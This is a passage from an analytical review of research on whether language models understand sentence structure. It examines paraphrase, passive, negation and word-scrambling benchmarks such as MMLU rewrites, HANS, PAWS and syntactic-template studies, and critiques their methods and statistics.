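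Memorisation is another possible cause. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that MMLU questions are widely available online. It proposes paraphrasing as a test of memorisation, since a model that recognises a question by its wording should do worse when the wording changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals, five had original scores within the range of their paraphrase scores, and one improved. Using synonyms would disrupt a memorised question more than making it passive would, especially if the synonyms also replaced the memorised answer. But a drop after paraphrasing could come from either memorisation or a flawed paraphrase.

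*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the instructions of 120 tasks using 26 types of paraphrase and tested five models. The median gain was 1.26% for vocabulary changes and 1.19% for syntax changes, and the possible losses were also similar across types. The test inputs stayed the same, so these figures concern shift in prompt phrasing. Still, they are not evidence that models are generally several times more sensitive to vocabulary than to syntax.

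### Why better models can lose more

On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy after lexical rewriting, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. Larger models lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA, where the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67. Syntactic rewriting gave the same contrast, with correlations of 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU.

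But harder wording can't lower a model's accuracy much if the model already scores near or below chance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, and the smallest Gemma model scored only 13.3%, presumably because many of its outputs were not valid answers.

Bad rewrites would make this effect stronger. Suppose that rewriting ruins a share q of the questions so thoroughly that every model has to guess. A model with original accuracy A, in per cent, then loses about

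q × (A − 25)

points. If q is 15%, a model at 80% loses about 8 points and a model at 40% only about 2, although the same questions are ruined for both. Dividing each model's drop by A − 25 gives the share of ruined questions that would be needed to explain its whole drop:

| Model | Original accuracy | Lexical drop | Share needed to explain the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
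| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

By this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models are less affected than the smaller ones, which reverses the paper's conclusion for these two families. In the Gemma 3 family, the figure stays between 18% and 20% from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The calculation is crude, because models can often rule out some options even in a damaged question. Still, it shows that the positive correlation on MMLU can occur even if larger models are not more fragile.

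If ruined questions were the only cause, the last column would be the same for every model. The figures are higher for small models, which suggests that these models also have trouble with some valid rewrites. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points even though a compressed version of it wrote the rewrites.

The syntactic drops are small enough that a few bad rewrites could explain them. For Llama-3.3-70B, bad rewrites would account for the whole 1.6-point drop if they ruined about 3% of the questions. Without a human check, it's impossible to know whether the true share is higher or lower.

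*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on rephrased problems from MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems. Rephrasing turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Weak models gained more than they lost, while strong models lost far more than they gained, and the paper concludes that the best models depend most on the original wording. This comparison has the same problem of unequal room, since strong models start with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

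Some of this pattern follows from how many questions each model originally answered correctly. If rephrasing changed the result for one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones, a model with 90 right answers out of 100 would lose nine and gain one. A model with 30 right answers would lose three and gain seven, even though both models are equally sensitive to wording. To compare sensitivity fairly, researchers should divide losses by the number of originally right answers and gains by the number of originally wrong ones.

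Thakur and colleagues also found that the models largely agreed on which rephrasings lowered accuracy the most. They take this as a sign that the fragility comes from the rephrasing rather than the model. Some rephrasings may be harder to understand, but one that changed the problem by mistake would also lower every model's accuracy. Researchers could use this agreement to choose which rephrasings people should check.

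### Answer changes that accuracy hides

Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, report consistency as well as accuracy. They rewrote 1,000 questions from CLOTH, a collection of teacher-created fill-in-the-blank questions. They switched between active and passive voice, moved optional phrases such as "in the morning", and inserted relative clauses, while keeping the correct answer the same.

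The accuracy of an unmodified Qwen-2.5-7B model fell from 76.2% to 72.3%, a net loss of about 39 correct answers. Its consistency was 91.9%, so about 81 answers changed, roughly twice the net loss. Some of these changes may have been from one wrong option to another, so the model lost between 39 and 60 correct answers and gained at most 21.

Gao and colleagues also tested the model with surface noise, such as typing errors and missing punctuation, on 1,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points, less than with the syntactic rewrites, but 17.3% of the answers changed, more than twice the share that changed with the rewrites. A test with a smaller accuracy drop can therefore have many more changed answers. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show that noise is more disruptive than syntax.

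Gao and colleagues then tried to make the model more stable:

| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Original accuracy | Rewritten accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.2% | 72.3% | 91.9% |
| Trained further on multiple-choice questions | 78.5% | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Trained further, with parse trees as extra input | 81.7% | 80.4% | 98.3% |

Further training on multiple-choice questions, including CLOTH, improved accuracy but not consistency. Adding parse trees, which show how a sentence's words group into phrases, improved both. This suggests that some of the unmodified model's changed answers came from difficulty with sentence structure. The evidence is not conclusive, because the version with parse trees also had far more trainable parameters.

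The inserted relative clauses complicate the result because they change the sentence's meaning. "The actor, who lived in Rome, praised the director" is longer than the original sentence and adds where the actor lived, though the correct answer may well stay the same. Gao and colleagues give one combined figure for all three kinds of edit, so the effect of the passive alone is unknown.

### Rewriting mathematics problems

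Mathematics problems have the advantage of a definite answer that doesn't depend on terms like "Hierarchy of needs". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (*Syntactic Blind Spots*, 2025) tested whether the syntax of some word problems causes models to fail. They gave four sets of arithmetic problems to five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and collected the problems each model got wrong. For each failed problem, they found the most similar sentence structure among the problems the same model had solved. A language model then rewrote the failed problem to follow that structure, and the model that had failed it tried again.

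On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reported accuracy rose for all five models. The gains ranged from 4.3 points for Qwen to 11.7 points for Granite. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many apparent reasoning errors come from unfamiliar phrasing.

However, they rewrote only the problems that a model had got wrong, so accuracy could only rise. Their formula adds the recovered answers to the original accuracy, which assumes that rewriting would not have turned any right answers wrong. Qwen originally solved about 1,115 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and recovered 57 after rewriting. If rewriting had also turned 5% of its right answers wrong, the net gain would have been about zero. That rate is realistic, since the unmodified model in the CLOTH test lost between 5% and 8% of its right answers after rewriting.

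The main results also lack a comparison with an ordinary paraphrase or a second attempt at the unchanged problem, so it is unclear how many of the recovered answers depended on the new structure. The rewriting model may have made some problems easier by removing narrative detail. For example, one problem opens with Luke at the beach, where he later notices something about the sandcastles. The rewrite states directly that he builds a sandcastle with four levels.

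Williamson and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, a score for syntactic complexity based on dependency locality theory. According to this theory, a sentence is harder to process when related words are far apart or when the reader has to keep many expectations open. The score has three parts:

score = (total integration cost / total discourse cost) + (highest storage cost / length) + total discourse cost

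Integration cost counts the content words that stand between a word and the word it depends on. Storage cost is the number of grammatical expectations still open at a given word. Discourse cost counts the nouns, names, numbers and verbs. On GSM8K, problems the models got wrong had significantly higher scores than those they got right. For LLaMA, the average was 28.1 for problems it got wrong and 23.5 for those it got right.

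The researchers describe the score as independent of length, but its last term, the discourse cost, is a count of content words. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the discourse cost is 5, while the integration term is a fraction and the storage term probably is too. A problem with twice as many such sentences would score roughly twice as high, even though its grammar was just as simple. Longer problems tend to involve more quantities and steps, so the result may mainly show that longer problems are harder. The hypothesis about syntax remains plausible, but a fair test would require rewriting all the problems, counting losses as well as gains, and keeping the number of content words constant.

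### When a rewrite keeps the meaning

Kostić and colleagues require each rewrite to be truth-conditionally equivalent to the original, meaning that both are true in exactly the same situations. "The actor praised the director" and its passive meet this standard because they differ only in emphasis.

Emphasis can still affect the meaning of a longer text. In "The actor praised the director. He had just won a prize", many readers would take "he" to be the actor. If the first sentence becomes "The director was praised by the actor", the director is a more natural choice. A pipeline that rewrites one sentence at a time can therefore preserve the meaning of each sentence but change who seems to have won the prize. This matters for SQuAD because its questions are about passages.

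Putting some sentences into the passive changes their truth conditions. "Every actor praised one director" can easily mean each actor praised a different director, but "One director was praised by every actor" suggests they all praised the same one. Linguists call this a difference in quantifier scope, because it depends on whether "every" or "one" applies first. Negation interacts with quantifiers in the same way. "Many critics did not praise the film" could be true even if many other critics did praise it, while "The film was not praised by many critics" usually means only a few did.

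The pipeline's conditions for forming a passive don't mention quantifiers or negation, so sentences like these would qualify. The rewriting model might still produce a safer wording, but the only safeguard is its instruction to preserve the content. This is a practical concern for MMLU because exam questions often depend on words such as "all", "only" and "not".

Whether a synonym keeps a sentence's meaning depends on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "bank" can become "financial institute" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" may be interchangeable in a conversation about a particular pet, but disliking chihuahuas does not imply disliking dogs. Counting shared words is also a poor check on a rewrite. Wahle pairs "Avoid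 procrastination" with a longer sentence that has the same meaning but shares none of its words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning but leaves every other word in place.

Classifying paraphrases by linguistic type doesn't guarantee that they keep the same meaning. In the study of 26 paraphrase types, one successful rewrite changed a request to determine how people feel about a text into a request to decide whether its sentiment is "positive, negative, or neutral". Wahle and colleagues describe this as more specific vocabulary, but the new instruction also lists the permitted answers, which the original did not. They acknowledge that their rewriting model sometimes confused one paraphrase type with another or produced the wrong type.

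The most direct check is to have people answer the rewritten questions without seeing the originals. If people who know the subject give the same answers as before, the rewrite has probably kept what matters for the test. Checking all 15,858 questions this way would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to estimate the share of bad rewrites and compare it with the drop in accuracy. Another language model could screen the rest, though it might miss the same scope differences as the model that did the rewriting.

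### Moral questions with and without negation

Negation is the hardest case for a test of this kind, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's claim. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tried to make negated and non-negated questions comparable. They tested 23 models on 14 moral dilemmas, with four versions of each and 30 attempts per version. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter could easily break into a business at night. The model has to agree or disagree with one of these proposals:

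| Frame | Proposal | Answer that counts as endorsing the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | They should rob the store to pay for the surgery. | agree |
| F1 | They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery. | disagree |
| F2 | They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | agree |
| F3 | They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | disagree |

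The last column is what Elkins and Chun call logical polarity normalisation, which converts every answer into an endorsement or a rejection of the same action. A model that always opposes the robbery should disagree with F0 and F2 and agree with F1 and F3, and the conversion would record all four answers as rejections.

They then calculate how often the model endorses the action in each frame. The syntactic variation index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. It is 0 for a model with the same rate in every frame and 1 for a model that always endorses the action in one frame and never in another. The average across models and dilemmas was 0.52. Small open models averaged 0.81, while American and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36.

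The normalisation removes the expected reversal between "agree" and "disagree", but it treats disagreement with "should not" as equivalent to agreement with "should", which is a different opinion. Someone may think the robbery would be excusable but not required, and so disagree with both F0 ("should") and F1 ("should not"). The normalisation records a rejection in F0 and an endorsement in F1, which gives this coherent view the maximum index of 1. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas for their moral ambiguity, which makes such a view especially reasonable.

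F2 and F3 also differ from the other frames in content, because they mention saving the daughter. A person can oppose the robbery and still reject the statement that the parents should not save their child. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the frames may differ in what they suggest, for example because "should not" implies that someone has considered the action. But the difference between a permitted action and a required one is logical.

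A model that answered "disagree" to every proposal would also appear sensitive to syntax. Its endorsement rate would be 0% in F0 and F2 and 100% in F1 and F3, giving an index of 1. Olmo 3 7B, one of the small open models, has an average index of 1.00, which is consistent with always disagreeing, although other response patterns could also produce it.

Undoing the normalisation shows how often the models actually disagreed, averaged over all the dilemmas:

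| Frame | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0: should do it | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| F1: should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| F2: goal, even if it means doing it | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| F3: not the goal, if it means doing it | 97% | 61% | 49% |

When "not" was added to "should", the commercial models disagreed much less often, as expected if they opposed most of the actions. The small open models disagreed slightly more often. Elkins and Chun conclude that these models respond to phrases such as "rob the store" and ignore the "not". That could explain the similar rates in F0 and F1, but so could a general tendency to disagree. It explains F2 and F3 less well. A model that ignored "not" should respond to both in roughly the same way, but disagreement rose from 54% to 97%, perhaps because the models disagreed with not saving the daughter.

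The index is also biased upward because it takes the largest difference among four measured rates. With 30 attempts per frame, a model with a 50% chance of endorsing an action in every frame would still have an average index of about 0.19, close to the study's limit of 0.2 for calling a model robust. The bias is smaller for models whose endorsement rates are closer to 0 or 1, and it can't account for an average of 0.52.

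The results do show that small open models handle these questions very differently from commercial ones. Gemini 3 Flash had an index of 0.00, so it is possible for a model to answer consistently under the normalisation. Elkins and Chun attribute the difference between the groups to investment in alignment, which is training a model to behave as people intend. But all the open models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so size could be just as important.

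To isolate syntax, the test would need an answer option for actions that are neither required nor forbidden, and a way to measure each model's general tendency to disagree. Using statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed would also help. A model that correctly accepts "The actor praised the director" has to reject "The actor did not praise the director", and no moral view could justify giving the same answer to both.

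## Testing whether a model notices a change of meaning

Tests that preserve a sentence's meaning cannot detect whether a model uses the words-only rule from the actor and director example, because that rule fails only on the role swap, "The director praised the actor", where the right answer changes.

A stricter score gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. Suppose a test contains 100 pairs of a sentence and its passive, and 100 pairs of a sentence and its role swap:

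| Way of answering | Sentence and passive | Sentence and role swap |
|---|---|---|
| Words-only rule | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% |
| Correct reading | 100% | 100% |

The words-only rule would still get 75% of the 400 single answers right, because it fails on only one sentence in four.

### HANS and its three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to catch shortcuts of this kind in natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it. The researchers suspected that models relied on three shortcuts:

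| Shortcut | Assumption | Item on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

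The training data favoured these shortcuts. Of the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, 2,158 support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could learn a separate rule for these exceptions and keep the shortcut for all other cases.

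HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 items each, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either role, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. They also chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the constructions they needed.

They then tested BERT, a language model from 2018, after fine-tuning it on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its HANS scores depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer:

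| Shortcut | Premise entails hypothesis | Premise does not entail hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The average of these six scores is about 55%, close to what random guessing would give, because BERT nearly always answered "entailment". Three other models, including one that received a parse tree with each sentence, scored at most 11% on any group of non-entailed items.

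The results for passives show why a meaning-preserving test is not enough. BERT scored 100% when a passive premise entailed the active hypothesis, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but 0% when the hypothesis reversed the roles. On the first kind of item alone, BERT would have appeared to have mastered the passive. It also scored 0% on role swaps between two active sentences.

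HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online workers who passed control questions averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts probably did not cause their errors.

### Information about roles and its use

BERT may have been able to tell a subject from an object even though it failed on role swaps. McCoy and colleagues point out that it did well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require that distinction. They attribute the failure more to the training data than to the model's design, since training on MNLI did little to make BERT use what it had learned about grammar.

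Their next experiment supports this. They added 30,000 items with the same structure as HANS to the training data, and BERT's score rose to about 100% in all six groups. To find out whether it had just memorised the templates, they withheld some of them from training and tested BERT on those. BERT scored 100% on the withheld role swaps but 0% on the withheld passives, whether the researchers had withheld the entailed kind or the non-entailed kind. In both cases the other kind of passive was still in the training data, so BERT had probably learned a new surface cue and gave every passive the same answer.

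The weakness persists in models of this type. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailed groups. Among the debiasing methods that left accuracy on entailed items intact, the best raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. The lexical overlap scores varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points before debiasing and 19 after.

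Larger language models may also contain information about roles that only weakly influences how they represent a sentence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of sentence pairs in four models. Representations were more similar when the sentences shared syntax, but not when the same participant performed the action in both. Human similarity judgements differed from the models' in this respect. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did capture the roles reliably and independently of syntax. These results concern representations rather than answers, so they don't establish how often such models would fail on a role swap.

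### PAWS and pairs of sentences with the same words

Paraphrase data contain a similar shortcut. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a collection of question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. In about 1,000 of these pairs, both questions use exactly the same words, and only 20% of those pairs differ in meaning. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York".

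*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) fills this gap with 108,463 sentence pairs that have high word overlap. A program labelled each word with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then swapped words that had the same label, and a language model selected the most natural result. This turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?"

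Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers needed another source of true paraphrases. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often moved phrases around but kept the content. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed.

BERT scored 90.5% on QQP after fine-tuning on it, but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would do about as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0%, compared with about 69% for a model that always answers "not a paraphrase", and did not lower its QQP score.

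A simpler model that represented a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% with the same extra training. On the pairs from Wikipedia, it scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", while BERT scored 90.4%. PAWS therefore separates models that can learn to use word order across a sentence from models that can't.

### Scrambled sentences

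Another way to test sensitivity to word order is to scramble the words. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 scrambled versions of each premise and hypothesis pair, with no word in its original position, and tested several models trained on MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, labelled 90.6% of the unscrambled MNLI items correctly. For 98.7% of the items, it gave at least one scrambled version the original item's label.

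That second figure is much less surprising than it looks. With three possible labels, a model that guessed separately each time would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1

The stricter measure is more informative. For 79.4% of the items, RoBERTa gave the original label to more than a third of the scrambled versions, while guessing would do so for about half of the items.

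The words-only rule would make the same decision before and after scrambling, but RoBERTa's answers sometimes changed. On items it had originally got right, it kept the right label for an average of 70.7% of the scrambled versions. Across all items, this implies an accuracy of roughly 67% on scrambled text, which is surprisingly high but well below its 90.6% on normal text.

It is less clear what a good model should do with such input. "Boats", "bars", "restaurants" and "close" suggest a likely answer even in a random order, so guessing may be reasonable. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled items to two experts, who matched the original labels 58% and 38% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but the researchers had selected the items for that reason, so the scores are not a fair comparison of people and the model.

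The researchers also trained RoBERTa to make its predictions on scrambled sentences as uncertain as possible. The share of MNLI items for which it labelled at least one scrambled version correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91%. But a model can detect scrambled sentences without correctly identifying who did what to whom in normal ones. A role swap is a better test of that ability, because both sentences are grammatical and each has a definite correct answer.

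### Scrambled text in pretraining

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) applied the scrambling earlier, during pretraining. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia articles with the words of each sentence in random order, then fine-tuned them on normal text for several tasks.

| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
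|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Scrambled sentences | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, but no information about word positions | 63.4% | 57.2% |

Pretraining on scrambled sentences lowered the score on PAWS, a test designed to require word order, by less than five points. But the model in the last row, which had no access to word positions in pretraining or fine-tuning, scored little better than a model that always gives the more common answer. So the model pretrained on scrambled text probably learned to use word order during fine-tuning, which included tens of thousands of PAWS pairs in normal order.

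A high PAWS score after such fine-tuning therefore shows that a model can learn to compare the word order of two sentences, but not that pretraining taught it grammar. A high score without fine-tuning on PAWS would be better evidence for that.

### Scrambled and incomplete sentences with recent models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated this kind of experiment with eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7. They shuffled words or removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns. To compare models with different original scores, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

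R = 100 × (score on damaged text − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI items and had an R of 63 on items without nouns. With chance at 33.3%, that R corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%.

With nouns removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses were trying to fool strong models, which left fewer surface cues in the data. Shuffling gave a similar contrast, with the four open-weight models keeping 32–52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any part of ANLI.

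Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception. Without nouns, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about these scores because they tested the model on only 400 items per task and could not correct for a bias toward one answer.

Without nouns in the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them and kept only 22% of its advantage by raw accuracy. The researchers then removed any constant preference for one label by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before choosing the highest, and the figure rose to 49%. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a shift towards one label, and the model could still tell many of the items apart.

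Memorisation could also explain good scores on damaged text, since MNLI is old and widely available. To test this, the researchers created 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When they removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on the others, although no model could have seen any of the new items. Removing function words such as "not" instead reversed this advantage.

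This is good evidence that the models were using surface cues, and that models can score well on familiar benchmarks by doing so. But a model may rely on a cue in a damaged sentence because nothing better is left, and still read a complete sentence correctly. The HANS items are stronger evidence because their sentences are complete and the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

### Sentence patterns as a cue to the subject

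Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a different surface cue, the association between a sentence pattern and a subject area. They define a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A trained model answered "France" to both, and the researchers suggest that it may have responded to the pattern instead of the meaning.

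To study the effect under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from a Wikipedia-based data set. Each fact connects two names, such as Paris and France, and belongs to a domain, such as country, occupation or genre. Each domain had its own template.

They then tested the models with five versions of each template. In the in-domain test, the template belonged to the same domain as the fact. In the cross-domain test, it came from another domain, so a fact about a country might appear in the template for genres. The table gives the country version of each prompt and the overall accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model:

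| Condition | Example | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 0.22 | 0.27 |
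| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The first four versions share one sequence of parts of speech, while the paraphrase changes it. With exact templates, the 1- and 13-billion-parameter models showed similar drops, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.94 to 0.40, so larger models were no less dependent on the template. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between syntax and domain, and that syntax can override meaning. They also report that such correlations can affect whether models refuse requests they were trained to refuse.

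### Whether the models relied on syntax

The drop from 0.92 to 0.51 shows that the template affected the answers. It also makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised pairs of names, because, as Shaib and colleagues point out, such a model should do equally well with every template.

The exact prompts don't specify which fact the model should give, because Shaib and colleagues used neutral phrases such as "a fundamental association" to avoid giving away the domain. Paris is associated with the Seine and the Louvre as well as France. Only the template indicated that the expected answer was a country, so learning to use it was the correct response to this training data.

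Some of the cross-domain errors are therefore hard to count as errors. One prompt stated that the United Kingdom has a fundamental association with something, and the expected answer was "London". The model answered "England", which is just as reasonable. Another prompt used the "instance of" template, which asks what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province" for Catalonia, but the expected answer was "Spain". The model seems to have followed the convention it had learned for that template.

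The antonym prompts are also weak evidence that syntax overrides meaning. In the country example, the researchers replaced "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment". These two reversals largely cancel out, because something that lacks detachment is attached. "France" remains a sensible answer, so a model that understood the sentence could well give it.

The disfluent prompts are the clearest test of the sequence of parts of speech, since they keep it and destroy everything else. In-domain accuracy fell to 0.22 on these prompts, but it should have stayed high if the model could choose the domain from the sequence alone. It was also slightly lower than the cross-domain accuracy of 0.27, so the right template gave the model no advantage. The model probably relied on a combination of sentence pattern and familiar words, or on function words such as "to have a", which the synonym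 prompt preserves.

This also weakens the inference from the opening example. When a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", it may simply associate the two names. A chat model may also assume that the user made a mistake and answer the most likely intended question, as people do with garbled messages. As a simple control, one could give the model the same words in another order, or "Paris" alone. If it still answered "France", the sentence pattern would not be needed to explain the answer.

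The training data were also unusual because each template predicted its domain perfectly, whereas the lexical overlap shortcut in MNLI had exceptions in 11% of relevant cases. The experiment shows that models can learn such a cue when nothing contradicts it, but not how strong the effect is after training on ordinary text, where questions about countries come in many forms and the same forms are used for many subjects.

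A better test would state the relation in the prompt. Shaib and colleagues suggest this when they contrast the location of Paris with the food people eat there. A model could learn to answer questions about countries in one pattern and questions about food in another, and then receive a food question in the country pattern. The answer "France" would clearly be wrong. If the model made this mistake more often in the country pattern than in a new one, the pattern would be the likely cause.

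### Sentiment140 and models with unknown training data

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models that they had not fine-tuned themselves. One of their tests used Sentiment140, a data set for sentiment classification. Since they did not know which templates the models had seen with which texts, they inferred it from the answers. If a model classified a text correctly with an exact template, that combination counted as in-domain. If it failed, the combination counted as cross-domain. They then tested the other four versions of each template:

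| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |

(In-domain accuracy comes before the arrow and cross-domain accuracy after it.)

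By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should do well on antonym and disfluent prompts in-domain and much worse cross-domain. None of the four models fully fits this pattern. OLMo-2, the only one known to have trained on these data, scored just 0.15 on in-domain disfluent prompts. GPT-4o-mini did better on disfluent prompts cross-domain than in-domain. GPT-4o showed the expected drop with antonyms but none with disfluent prompts. Llama-4-Maverick showed no drop with synonyms and did far better with a garbled instruction than with a clear one.

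The drops with synonyms have a simpler explanation. Suppose one template is clear and another is confusing. The model will often succeed with the clear one and fail with the confusing one, so the method labels the first in-domain and the second cross-domain. Replacing a few words with synonyms doesn't change which template is clearer, so accuracy differs again. Any lasting sensitivity to the wording of a prompt would produce this result, whether or not the model had learned to connect a template with a domain.

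The samples may also have been very small. Llama's in-domain scores are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, which would fit groups of only six and nine items. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit groups of eight and nine. If the groups were that small, a single answer would change a score by 11 to 17 points. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative because they could not confirm those models' training data. They did not test reasoning models.

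The antonym prompts for Sentiment140 include real changes of meaning. One pairs a text labelled "positive" with the question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and the options "positive", "negative" and "neutral". GPT-4o-mini answered "positive" in one such case, which suggests that it missed the "not". In another it answered "neutral", which is correct for the question as written, but the expected answer was still "positive". A low score on these prompts can therefore indicate that the model noticed the change.

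## Generalising to unseen sentence structures

Shaib and colleagues put a fact about a country into the template for genres. Their model had already learned that template, so only its use with countries was new. Tests of structural generalisation instead use a grammatical structure, or a combination of structures, that was absent from the training examples.

It is hard to show that a large pretraining corpus lacks a particular sentence structure, because the same structure may occur with different words. Researchers therefore generate training sentences from a small grammar, leave out one construction, and train or fine-tune a model on the rest. They then know exactly what was missing from that stage of training.

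### COGS and its logical forms

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a data set of this kind for semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, called a logical form. Here is one training item with one held-out item:

| | Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Emma ate the cake on the table | `*cake(x3); *table(x6); eat.agent(x1, Emma) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)` |
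| Held out | The cake on the table burned | `*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)` |

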